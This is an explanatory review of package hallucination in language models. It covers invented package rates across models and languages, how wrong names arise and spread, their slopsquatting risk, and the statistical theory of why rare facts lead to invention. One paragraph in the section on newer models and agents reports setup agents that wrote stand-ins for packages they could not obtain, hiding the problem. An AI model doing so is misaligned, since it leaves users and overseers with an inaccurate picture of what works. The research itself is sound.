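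These results don't rule out larger models doing better on ordinary prompts, because remembering a real package for a task is a different skill from noticing that a requested one does not exist. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better than the other large models, at 31 percent on nonexistent packages and features overall and 50 percent on npm packages and crates. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model tested, accepted every false npm and Rust name.

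Larger models probably invent fewer packages on ordinary requests, and size seems to matter most among the smallest models. But nobody has tested a wide range of sizes in several programming languages while holding training and prompts fixed. Rates often differ more between models of the same size than between sizes.

### A smaller Claude with a lower rate

Churilov's comparison of two Claude models is another case where the larger model did not do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller and cheaper model, had a lower mention-level rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 4.09 percent) and a lower generation-level rate (2.34 against 2.75 percent). Sonnet also refused far more prompts (18.8 against 1.3 percent), so counting only answered prompts would widen the generation-level gap to about 2.4 against 3.4 percent.

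In earlier versions, Churilov partly credited Haiku's extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. He withdrew this explanation after finding that his code had not turned the setting on for either model. He now says that differences in the later stages of training are a possible cause, but that he cannot test this and has no mechanism to offer.

Haiku's lower overall rate looks less like a general advantage when the results are broken down. Its rate was lower than Sonnet's in Python (4.38 against 5.13 percent) but higher in JavaScript (2.04 against 1.67 percent). Haiku did better on prompts that a model had written from package descriptions, but not on Stack Overflow questions. On questions from 2023, Haiku's rate was 3.46 percent and Sonnet's was 2.56 percent. Sonnet could therefore have had the lower overall rate on a benchmark with more Stack Overflow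 questions or more JavaScript.

### Python against JavaScript

All 14 models that wrote both languages in the 2024 study had higher rates of invented packages in JavaScript, averaging 21.3 percent compared with 15.8 percent in Python. But all five of Churilov's models had higher rates in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Sonnet's Python rate was three times its JavaScript rate. The contrast is greater when measured by the share of responses containing an invented package, which was 3.9 to 5.9 percent in Python and 0.6 to 1.1 percent in JavaScript.

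Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's simple naming conventions more thoroughly than Python's, which mix hyphens, underscores and dots and allow import names that differ from package names. This variety gives a model more ways to get a name wrong. The explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

The reversal may also partly reflect how the studies collected package names, not just when they were done. *Importing Phantoms* had already found Python worse than JavaScript for nine of its 11 models, which date mostly from 2024. Like Churilov, it took package names from code that models wrote, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got nearly all their names by asking models for lists. Djire and colleagues also asked for lists, and their results were split: four models did worse in JavaScript, three did worse in Python, and one tied. Code and lists may expose different errors,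 because a JavaScript program can often work without any package, but a model asked to list packages has to name some. Correct import names mistaken for invented packages also raise Python's rate, and Churilov removed only the common ones.

Some of the 2024 data counts against this explanation. When models wrote install commands without being asked, JavaScript still had the higher rate for ten of the 14 models. Some of these comparisons use fewer than a hundred commands, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Running Churilov's extraction on the code samples that Spracklen and colleagues published would show how much of the reversal comes from the method.

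Researchers have used registry size to explain opposite results. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues attributed the higher JavaScript rate to npm's larger and more fragmented collection of names. *Importing Phantoms* suggests that npm's size could lower the rate, because an invented name is more likely to match an existing package. Both effects could be real, but neither study separated them. The second effect would also make JavaScript look safer than it is, since a package that happens to exist may have nothing to do with the task.

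Rust had the highest average rate of invented packages in both *Importing Phantoms* and the study by Djire and colleagues. *Importing Phantoms* gives two possible reasons: crates.io has far fewer registered names, and models probably see less Rust code in training. It could not check the second because it had no figures for how much Rust was in the models' training data.

The ranking of languages changes again when the request itself names a nonexistent package. Dasu and colleagues found that, across all 17 models, such names were accepted 94 percent of the time for npm packages, 87 percent for Rust crates, 63 percent for Python modules and 33 percent for Java packages. JavaScript did best in Churilov's test and worst in this one, so no language is safest for every kind of request.

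### Real questions and synthetic prompts

The effect of prompt source also reversed between 2024 and 2026. In 29 of the 30 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, models invented packages at a higher rate on Stack Overflow questions than on prompts written by Llama-2. The exception was GPT-3.5 in Python. CodeLlama 7B, for example, invented 32.5 percent of its Python packages on Stack Overflow questions and 21.5 percent on the Llama-2 prompts.

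With the same prompts, all five of Churilov's models did worse on the synthetic ones. Pooled over the models, the rates were as follows:

| Prompt source | From before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Synthetic prompts | 4.79% | 5.44% |

Churilov cautiously suggests that synthetic prompts differ more from the models' training data and so bring out errors that ordinary questions do not. That could explain the 2026 result, but the same order should then also have appeared in 2024.

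The way the researchers collected names is a better explanation for the reversal, though no one has tested it. In 2024, models had to recommend packages even for Stack Overflow questions that needed none, whereas in 2026 a model could answer those questions with plain code without adding to the count. The synthetic prompts come from descriptions of particular packages, so they usually call for a package, and the model has to recall its name under either method.

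GPT-5.4-mini's rate of invented packages rises from under 2 percent on Stack Overflow questions to between 5 and 6 percent on synthetic prompts. This three- to fourfold difference is much larger than any difference among the five models' overall rates. Churilov calls rates on curated questions a lower bound for what users will meet, but whether that holds depends on how often they ask for something that needs an unfamiliar package. A programmer who mostly asks common questions could see a lower rate than Churilov's headline figures.

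### Newer models and agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published rate of invented packages on ordinary prompts for models released after March 2026. The evidence for recent commercial models covers the four that Churilov tested, plus GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus in Rust. Dasu and colleagues tested several open models from 2026, such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, but their results don't provide this rate. Of their 361 requests, 270 had no correct solution, and for the other 91 they counted every kind of code hallucination together.

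There also appears to be no comparable rate for coding agents that can search the web or consult a registry. Churilov left agents out and noted that looking names up could eliminate the problem for them. The nearest evidence is how often agents add packages at all. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents proposed to software projects. The agents' code imported libraries in 29.5 percent of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3 percent. Agents working on existing projects may therefore have fewer chances to invent a package than models writing programs from scratch.

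*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found that setup agents that could not obtain a required package often wrote a stand-in for it, hiding the problem instead of solving it. A count of invented names in the finished code would miss those cases. It would also miss any invented name that an agent tried to install and then replaced, even though a malicious package could run during the attempt.

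## What the invented names look like and how often they recur

The 2024 study of Python names found that most invented names were not slightly altered copies of real ones, and that many came back when somebody repeated the prompt. This suggests that they are not random slips. However, the names that the most models shared tended to be close to real ones.

### Distance from real names

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the usual measure of how different two names are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. The distance from `pil` to `pillow` is 3, and the distance from the npm package `cross-env` to `crossenv` is 1, because only the hyphen is deleted. In 2017 an attacker published a package named `crossenv`, hoping that people would mistype `cross-env`.

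Spracklen and colleagues measured the distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real one:

- 1 or 2 edits: 13.4 percent
- 3 to 5 edits: 37.9 percent
- 6 or more edits: 48.6 percent, including 20.2 percent at 10 or more

The models in that study referred to invented Python packages about 193,000 times in all, so these figures apparently count each distinct name once, whether it appeared one time or hundreds of times.

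Invented Rust names look much closer to real ones than invented Python names do. Excluding misplaced modules, Zheng and colleagues found that 86.5 percent of invented crate references were within five edits of a real crate, and 40.8 percent were within two. They contrast this with the Python result, but they counted every occurrence, so names that recur often have more influence on the percentages. Some of the close matches may also arise because their extraction software seems to have added a stray letter to standard Rust types.

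A different version of the Python figures has since spread. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, writes that the study found 38 percent of invented names to be conflations of two real things, 13 percent typo variants and 51 percent pure fabrications. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article, repeats the split. The study doesn't classify names this way. The 13 and 38 percent are the shares in its first two distance bins, relabeled. The 51 percent doesn't match the third bin, and the three shares add up to 102 percent. The first two bins add up to 51 percent, so somebody may have assigned the share of names within five edits to the names beyond five.

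Gooding's earlier article for Socket, another security company, *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025), gives the percentages correctly but calls the names closest to real ones simple typos and the most distant ones fully fabricated.

Distance doesn't show how a name came about, so it can't support labels like these. Each wrong name below now exists or belongs to a scope with an owner, and the last column gives its likely origin.

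| Wrong name | Right package | Edits | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pil` | `pillow` | 3 | Import name |
| `huggingface-cli` | `huggingface_hub` | 4 | Command name |
| `skimage` | `scikit-image` | 5 | Import name |
| `react-codeshift` | `react-codemod` | 5 | Parts of two names |
| `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` | `@opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger` | 6 | Naming pattern |
| `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` | `@dbml/cli` | 10 | Command name |
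| `bs4` | `beautifulsoup4` | 11 | Import name |

Import names used as package names range from 3 to 11 edits, and with slightly finer bins they would fall into all three of the upper ranges. Under the popular labels, `bs4` would count as a pure fabrication, even though it is the correct name for loading the package in code.

The study also measured the distance to the nearest real name, which may not be the one the model got wrong. For example, `@opentelemetry/auto`, from the Haiku answer, is only three edits from `@opentelemetry/api`, which has nothing to do with the mistake. It is seven edits from `@opentelemetry/sdk-node`, the package the code needed, and 22 from `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, whose beginning it matches exactly. With more than half a million names on PyPI, a short string is also likely to be close to one of them by chance, unlike a long one.

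### How models arrive at wrong names

The best-documented case of two names run together is `react-codeshift`. It combines `jscodeshift`, Facebook's general tool for rewriting code automatically, with `react-codemod`, a collection of rewriting scripts for React, a library for building web pages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a single change to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents. At least two of them contained commands to run `react-codeshift`, including paths to scripts inside the nonexistent package.

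Other people copied the files, mostly by duplicating the whole repository, and somebody translated them into Japanese. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. By then it was in 237 repositories, all of which trace back to the one change. The case shows how widely one invented name can spread, but not that models produce this name often. Nobody watched the model write it, so the claim that it came from the two real names is an inference from its form, though a convincing one.

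*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, describes similar splicing in Python. Park had 11 models write code for 100 web-development tasks that called for the latest libraries. Most answers contained no invented names, but tasks that combined several new libraries could produce two to four at once. Park gives examples of spliced names but does not count them. One of them also appears in his diagram of the tasks, so the model may have taken it from the prompt.

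A model can also extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. In another of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which doesn't exist. The real package for sending data to Jaeger, a tool for viewing traces, is `@opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger`. The invented name puts the kind of data (trace) before the format, as does the name of a real package the model loaded on the next line, `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only the scope wrong when it wrote `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader`, since the real package is `@jsdevtools/coverage-istanbul-loader`.

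Churilov's main example of an overextended convention is `@ember/service`. Programs written with Ember, a framework for building web applications, can load a module by that name. But no package has that name, because Ember ships the module inside its main package, where its build tools find it. All five of his models produced four names of this kind, 148 times in total. Some of those may not be mistakes, because his exception for correct import lines covers only Python. An Ember program that correctly loads `@ember/service` still counts as containing an invented name.

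That example fits a third route equally well, in which the model uses an import name where a package name belongs. People made this mistake long before language models did. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) describes how users might try to install Beautiful Soup, a library for reading web pages, as `bs4`, because that is the name they import in code. Its developers keep a dummy package under `bs4` so that nobody else can exploit the confusion. The paper found about 3,500 PyPI packages that might be exploiting such a mismatch, checked 50 by hand and found no attacks.

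Raj and Sahu's tool flagged several more names of this type in answers from small open models. Besides `pil`, they include `skimage`, `faiss` (ten times), `tabula` and `camelot`, all of which somebody has registered. For the last three, people usually want `faiss-cpu`, `tabula-py` and `camelot-py`. As with `pil`, some of these names probably came from correct import lines.

Models also invent package names based on real commands. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a command called `huggingface-cli`, which users got by installing `huggingface_hub` with an optional extra. Models treated the command's name as a package name. Similarly, Gemini mentioned the real command `sql2dbml` but linked to a package called `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, although the command comes with `@dbml/cli`.

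Finally, a model may take a name from another programming language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7 percent of the invented Python names (6,705) were real npm packages. Eight other registries, including those for R, Rust and Ruby, accounted for only 663 names in total. Some of the npm matches may be coincidences rather than names borrowed from JavaScript, because npm had about nine times as many names as PyPI, and a plausible name that a model made up some other way could easily match one of them. The study did not check how often equally plausible names from another source match npm packages, so it cannot separate borrowing from coincidence.

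The Rust study gives somewhat better evidence of borrowing. Zheng and colleagues judged that 38.9 percent of the names that recurred more than ten times, again excluding the misplaced modules, clearly came from another language or from a platform such as Windows or Android. Park also saw Cursor, a coding tool with live web search, use the name of an npm plugin in a Python program. He suggests that search results from several languages may have caused the mix-up. If so, web search would sometimes add this kind of error.

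Almost none of the invented names come from models remembering deleted packages. Spracklen and colleagues expected such memory to matter and compiled a list of 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Only 133 of these appeared among the invented names, making up 0.17 percent of those names. A few such names are still dangerous. Churilov found that his models suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware since removed by the registries.

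For Python and JavaScript, none of these studies reports what share of invented names arose by each route. The shares would be hard to measure because a name like `@ember/service` fits two routes, and researchers usually have only the finished name.

### Repeating the prompt

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and reran each one ten times. Of the original invented names, 43 percent came back in all ten reruns, 39 percent in none, and 18 percent in only some. The test covered four models, all writing Python.

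This pattern implies that the probability of recurring differs greatly from one invented name to another. The model gives some names nearly every time, while others are closer to accidents. Suppose instead that every name had the same probability p of returning in any one rerun, independently of the other reruns. The chance of returning in all ten would be p¹⁰, and the chance of never returning would be (1 − p)¹⁰. For 43 percent of names to return every time, p would have to be about 0.92, but then the chance that a name never returned would be about one in a hundred billion. Setting p to 0.09 gives the observed 39 percent that never return, but then almost no name would return every time.

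The split may look sharper than it would for ordinary users. If Spracklen and colleagues kept the near-zero temperature of their main package questions, names that came from the question about the task would nearly always recur, because that question never changed. Names that came from the question about the code could disappear, because the model wrote new code for each run at a higher temperature. The two peaks may therefore partly reflect the two questions. The repeated names are still evidence against the random account, since a name that keeps recurring at near-zero temperature is one that the model gives the highest probability. But 43 percent may overstate how reliably a user or an attacker would see the same name again.

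Spira and colleagues found a similar range with newer models and a different kind of name. They asked six models for the command to copy a GitHub repository but gave only the repository's name, so the model had to supply the owner. They sent each request to each model 100 times. For the ten recent repositories, one answer made up at least 90 percent of responses in 12 of the 60 combinations of model and repository, and in a few of those 12 the answer was correct. At the other extreme, one model gave 91 different answers to the same request.

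### Names that several models invent

A model may repeatedly invent a name that no other model produces. In the 2024 study of 16 models, 81 percent of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output. This surprised Spracklen and colleagues, because several models belonged to the same families and had presumably learned from the same data.

Churilov's 2026 results show more agreement. He compared models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names that two models both invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented:

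J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 0 if two models have no invented names in common and 1 if their lists are identical. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most similar lists, sharing 344 of their 1,005 distinct names, for a similarity of 0.342. The mean over all ten pairs was 0.219. The fraction of each list that is also on the other is higher than the similarity. For two lists of equal length, it is about 36 percent at a similarity of 0.219 and about half at 0.342.

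Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, but the names they invented were no more alike than those from rival companies' models. Their similarity was 0.176, close to the lowest of any pair. The training that each company does in private is therefore probably not the main reason models share invented names.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names in the data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42 percent. This helps reconcile the results with those of 2024. A list of distinct names consists mostly of rare inventions by single models, so the 81 percent from 2024 is a poor guide to how often a user will see a name that other models also invent.

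Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit from a registered package, and these make up 1,571 of the 2,699 references. Churilov's earlier versions used a limit of two edits, but he dropped it because 81 of the 104 names qualified, which he considered uninformative given the five million names in the two registries. The same doubt applies less strongly to one edit, because nobody has measured how many made-up names would come that close by chance. It is also unclear what the single edit usually is, because Churilov rightly no longer prints the names, apart from the Ember scope. A missing plural would suggest a different cause from a swapped digit.

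### Wrong text or shared habits

Churilov proposes two possible causes for the shared names, wrong usage in public text and overextended naming conventions. He does not try to decide between them, and both could contribute.

If the models copied wrong package names from their training text, each exact name should appear as a package in text older than the models, and a model trained without that text should not produce it. If they extended naming conventions, different models should produce the same names even for software that no training text mentions.

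The repository tests by Spira and colleagues come close to checking the second prediction. The recent projects in those tests date from September 2024 to December 2025, and most were probably too new to be in the models' training data. All six models sometimes gave the repository's own name as its owner. For a project called librepods, which belongs to the user kavishdevar, five of the six answered `librepods/librepods` in 76 to 87 percent of cases (the team has since registered that name). With the ten other recent repositories, the pattern appeared in 40 of the 60 combinations of model and repository. Text about most of these projects can hardly be the source, so the models must share a tendency to guess this way. But the request already contained the repository's name, which is half the answer, and repeating it is about the simplest guess available. A request for a package to do a task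 doesn't contain part of the package's name, so the result may not carry over.

Some of the Rust results fit copied usage better. The models' lists of wrong names had a mean similarity of 0.44 when the error was treating a module as a crate, compared with 0.16 for other invented crates. Models thus agree far more when the wrong name is a real string with a different role, which they would all have seen in training. But Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may be carrying over the import style of languages like Python, which would also be a convention.

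A cleaner test of conventions would use a fictional family of packages. A researcher could put the documentation for all but one of them into the prompt and ask for code that needs the missing package. If models from different companies then invented the same name for it, they could not have copied that name. To test for copied usage, the researcher could search a model's training text for the shared names, at least for models whose developers have published that text.

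Such a search has to distinguish old text from new, because names invented by models now appear in public text. Durnas recounts that Alibaba copied the install command for `huggingface-cli` into the instructions for one of its public repositories when no genuine package had that name. The 237 repositories that mention `react-codeshift` could also become training data for later models. A wrong name in text from 2025 or 2026 may be an earlier model's mistake, so only text from before models wrote much public code can show that people made the mistake first.

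## Why rare facts lead to invention in theory

A model can invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for an idealised model whose probabilities match its training data. The rate at which such a model produces false statements is about equal to the chance that a new true statement is missing from its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". Neither paper applies its theorem to software packages, and package names meet only some of the theorems' conditions.

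### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 observations from public code, each pairing a task with a package that does it. Some pairs turn up hundreds of times, while 1,200 turn up exactly once. The researcher wants to know how likely the next observation is to be a pair that is not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of items seen once by the number of observations:

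1,200 / 10,000 = 12 percent

To see why this works, we can remove one observation at random and look for the same pair among the other 9,999. The pair will be missing only if the removed observation was one of the 1,200, which happens 12 percent of the time. The next observation should be new to the whole collection about as often.

A pair with probability q appears exactly once in n observations with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate divides the number of such pairs by n, so this pair adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to it on average. The pair is absent from all n observations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ on average to the true probability that the next observation is new. Summed over all pairs, the two averages differ by at most 1/n. The estimate from a single collection can be further off. Kalai and Vempala use a guarantee from earlier work that an estimate from 10,000 independent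 observations is within about 5 percentage points of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. With a million observations, the margin is about half a point.

This share of once-seen observations is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It differs from the share of distinct pairs that appear only once. If the 10,000 observations contain 3,000 distinct pairs, 40 percent of those pairs are singletons, but the singleton rate is still 12 percent.

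### From missing facts to false ones

Kalai and Vempala work with a simplified world:

- The training documents are independent samples from one unchanging source. Each states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true.
- The model generates statements without a prompt.
- Plausible false statements outnumber true ones by at least eˢ to one, where s is a measure of how rare the truth is.
- Given the training data, all statements missing from it are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in future text.

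The last condition makes the facts arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data reveals them. An example is what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get rule-governed facts wrong.

The theorem also needs a definition of calibration for whole facts. The definition groups together all the statements to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average frequency in real text. Miscalibration, written Mis, measures the total departure from calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration for single tokens would not be enough, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated for tokens but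 mostly wrote gibberish.

Let n be the number of training documents and η the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − η:

false statement rate ≥ singleton rate − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

In the package illustration, suppose that the model is perfectly calibrated, that there are a million plausible false pairs for every true one, and that η is 0.05. The third term is then negligible and the last is 5.4 percentage points, so at least 6.6 percent of the pairs the model generates will be false. With a million observations and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to 11.5 percent. If there are only a thousand plausible false pairs for every true one, the third term alone lowers the minimum by 6 percentage points.

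The proof goes as follows:

1. By Good–Turing, about 12 percent of future true observations will be pairs that are missing from the training data.
2. A calibrated model must give the missing pairs, taken together, about 12 percent of its probability. It could fall a little short if it put some missing pairs in the same group as pairs it had seen, but there are too few seen pairs for this to make much difference.
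3. Almost all the missing pairs are false, and the data contains nothing to distinguish the true ones. However the model divides its 12 percent among them, it can expect to put at most a fraction e⁻ˢ of its total probability on true ones.
4. Nearly all of the 12 percent therefore goes to false pairs. The remaining terms in the formula turn this statement about averages into a guarantee for a single model.

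A model that never generated a missing pair would make no errors, but its miscalibration would be at least 12 points and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate. It memorises every fact in the data and, with a probability equal to the singleton rate, outputs a random statement that is not in the data. Therefore, no general proof can raise the minimum error rate for such models much above the singleton rate.

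That memorising model gets the once-seen facts right and errs only on facts it never saw. The singletons only help to estimate how many facts it never saw. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to know a package better after seeing it a hundred times than after seeing it twice. Real models often need to see a fact several times to learn it, which would add errors above the theoretical minimum.

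### Generating an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues instead compare generating valid answers with answering the yes-or-no question "Is this valid?" Generating should be at least as hard, because a model that generates only valid answers has to rule out invalid ones. They express this as an inequality.

For each prompt, they divide the plausible responses into valid and wrong ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items are responses from the training data, all valid, and half are wrong responses chosen at random. The model takes the test through its probabilities. It accepts a response if it gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses to any prompt. Let m be the share of items it misjudges, and k the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. Then:

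error rate when generating ≥ 2m − k/K − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's own responses that have a probability above 1/K and the share of responses in the training data that do.

The model can misjudge an item in two ways. If it accepts a wrong response, it must give that response a probability above 1/K, so it will also generate it fairly often. This adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to m, because wrong responses make up only half of the test. If it rejects valid responses, real text often contains responses that the model gives low probability. When δ is small, the model must generate low-probability responses about as often. Few of these can be valid, because each prompt has at most k valid responses, each with a probability of at most 1/K, so the rest are errors.

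Suppose a prompt has one right package and 1,000 plausible wrong names. A model that cannot distinguish the right name from the wrong ones might give each of the 1,001 names the same probability, which is just under the threshold of 1/1,000. It then rejects every name, including the valid half of the test, so m is 0.5. No name is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/1,000, or 99.9 percent. The actual rate is 1,000/1,001, which is also about 99.9 percent.

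Lecture notes from MIT check the inequality on two models that make no errors. One always answers "I don't know", so its δ is close to 1. The other repeats valid statements from its training data at random. It passes the judging test and has a δ of 0, so the inequality doesn't require it to make errors.

This δ is a much weaker form of calibration than the earlier theorem's because it concerns only one threshold. Neither form involves the confidence a model expresses in words. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have made that change.

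### The singleton rate with prompts

The inequality forces errors only if there is some reason for the model to fail the judging test. Arbitrary facts are one such reason. Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has a single correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other prompt. The training data sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives "I don't know". They define the singleton rate as the number of prompts answered exactly once, divided by all N training examples, and they ignore "I don't know" when counting answers. With at least 99 percent probability:

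error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In their example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. This is slightly loose because the formula divides by the number of training examples, including repeats, and the error rate gives more weight to prompts that come up often.

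The third term also makes the guarantee weak for small collections. With 10,000 examples, the term is 90 percentage points, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 12 percent. With a million it is 11.8 points, and with 100 million it is 1.5. The theorem is therefore useful only for very large collections, although the relationship could still hold approximately in smaller ones. The paper also gives a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so here too the minimum could not be much higher.

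In this theorem, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. Programmers almost never write in public code that they don't know which package to load, so a calibrated model trained on that code will nearly always output a package name.

### Ways around the theorems

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that hallucination is not inevitable. Their theorem applies to pretrained models, and developers can make these models err less in later training, though this makes them somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (May 2026), lists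 retrieval and tool use among effective remedies. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common scoring rules reward guessing, which would explain why errors persist after later training.

A model that declines every request makes no errors but is useless, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, so avoiding errors has to be weighed against the number of questions the model can reliably answer. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines a related trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of the valid range. For example, a model that recommended numpy for everything would never invent a package, but it would also never recommend any other real one.

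Calibration is the weak point in applying either theorem to finished products. If the miscalibration term, δ or Mis, is large, the bounds guarantee nothing. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect even for pretrained models because, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, their theorem uses a different kind of calibration. They also show that a model can predict text well without hallucinating often. Their example is a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It makes false statements less than 1 percent of the time, yet its score for predicting a document worsens by less than 7 bits, which is very little for a long document.

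That might suggest that giving up calibration solves the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it isn't enough if the model still says new things. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is a statement missing from its training data. If all missing statements are equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − η:

false statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − T/(ηM))

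Here T is the largest possible number of true statements and M is the number of missing ones. When M is much larger than T, nearly every new statement a model produces is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. The result also closes a gap in Kalai and Vempala's work. Without the assumption that missing statements have equal expected frequencies, their result no longer guarantees hallucination once the training data is large enough, so more data alone might still have ended it. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which outputs are true could reduce errors even while a model keeps producing new statements. For package names, a registry can provide that feedback.

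Some writers use a different argument, from computability theory, to claim that hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that even if errors are unavoidable on some inputs in an infinite set, they can be made arbitrarily rare with enough good data and a suitable algorithm. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala, because the singleton rate can fall towards zero with enough data. But it does make the computability argument little help in predicting how often a model will invent a package, especially since the list of real packages on any given day is finite.

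In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time and varying how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. They also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found more false statements when there were more singletons. But the size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they advise against using the bound to calculate the actual rate.

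They then deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating a few training examples. In one test with T5-Small, a small Google model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. With two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's code models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10 percent. Miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum for errors, but a model can still make more errors than that.

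### How well package names fit

The theory's prediction depends heavily on which facts one counts. For the fact that a package exists, the closest case in the literature is Kalai and Vempala's discussion of article titles. They expect most titles to appear several times in a large training set, since authors and indexes both list them, so they see no statistical reason that a model must invent any. They suggest that limited capacity may be why models invent titles anyway. Similarly, the name of a package that other projects use appears in its documentation and in those projects' code. Rarely used packages may appear only once or not at all.

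The singleton rate is probably higher for facts about which package does a given task or contains a given component, because there are many more of these facts. But a model can get such a fact wrong without inventing a name. For example, a model that loaded `NodeSDK` from `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` would be using the wrong package, but a real one. If 12 percent of answers were wrong and three quarters of the wrong answers named real packages, only 3 percent of all answers would name an invented package. So the singleton rate for these facts can be high even when the rate of package hallucination is low.

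Requests for packages also tend to have several right answers, including code that needs no package at all. The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes only one right answer, apart from "I don't know". The general inequality allows several, but it subtracts k/K, the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A single request with very few plausible wrong answers could make that term so large that the inequality guarantees nothing for the whole set.

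Package names are also partly regular. A model that has seen a dozen OpenTelemetry packages can guess the next one better than chance, which breaks the assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala have a relaxed version of their theorem for such cases. It multiplies the 3e⁻ˢ/η term by r, which limits how much likelier than average any missing statement can be to be true. With a million false pairs for each true one and η at 0.05, an r of 1,000 lowers the minimum error rate by 6 percentage points, and an r of 10,000 lowers it by 60. Where naming patterns are informative, the theorem's minimum is therefore much lower, and a model that learned the patterns well could make fewer errors.

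Learned patterns can also cause errors, and the general inequality covers these because it doesn't assume that facts are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues add that a model may misjudge validity because it cannot represent a distinction or because its training text contains false statements. If a model has learned the form of OpenTelemetry names, but its probabilities do not separate `@opentelemetry/auto` from the real names, it will fail the judging test on those names. As long as δ is small, it will then generate some of the invalid names.

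Public code also violates the assumption that observations are independent, because programmers copy it. If 200 projects copy one file, a fact that somebody wrote once in that file no longer counts as a singleton. Developers often remove duplicates before training, which raises the singleton rate again. Someone with access to the training data could compute the rate for each programming language, though the result would depend on how thoroughly the developers had removed copies. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that such simple statistics can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is well enough calibrated.

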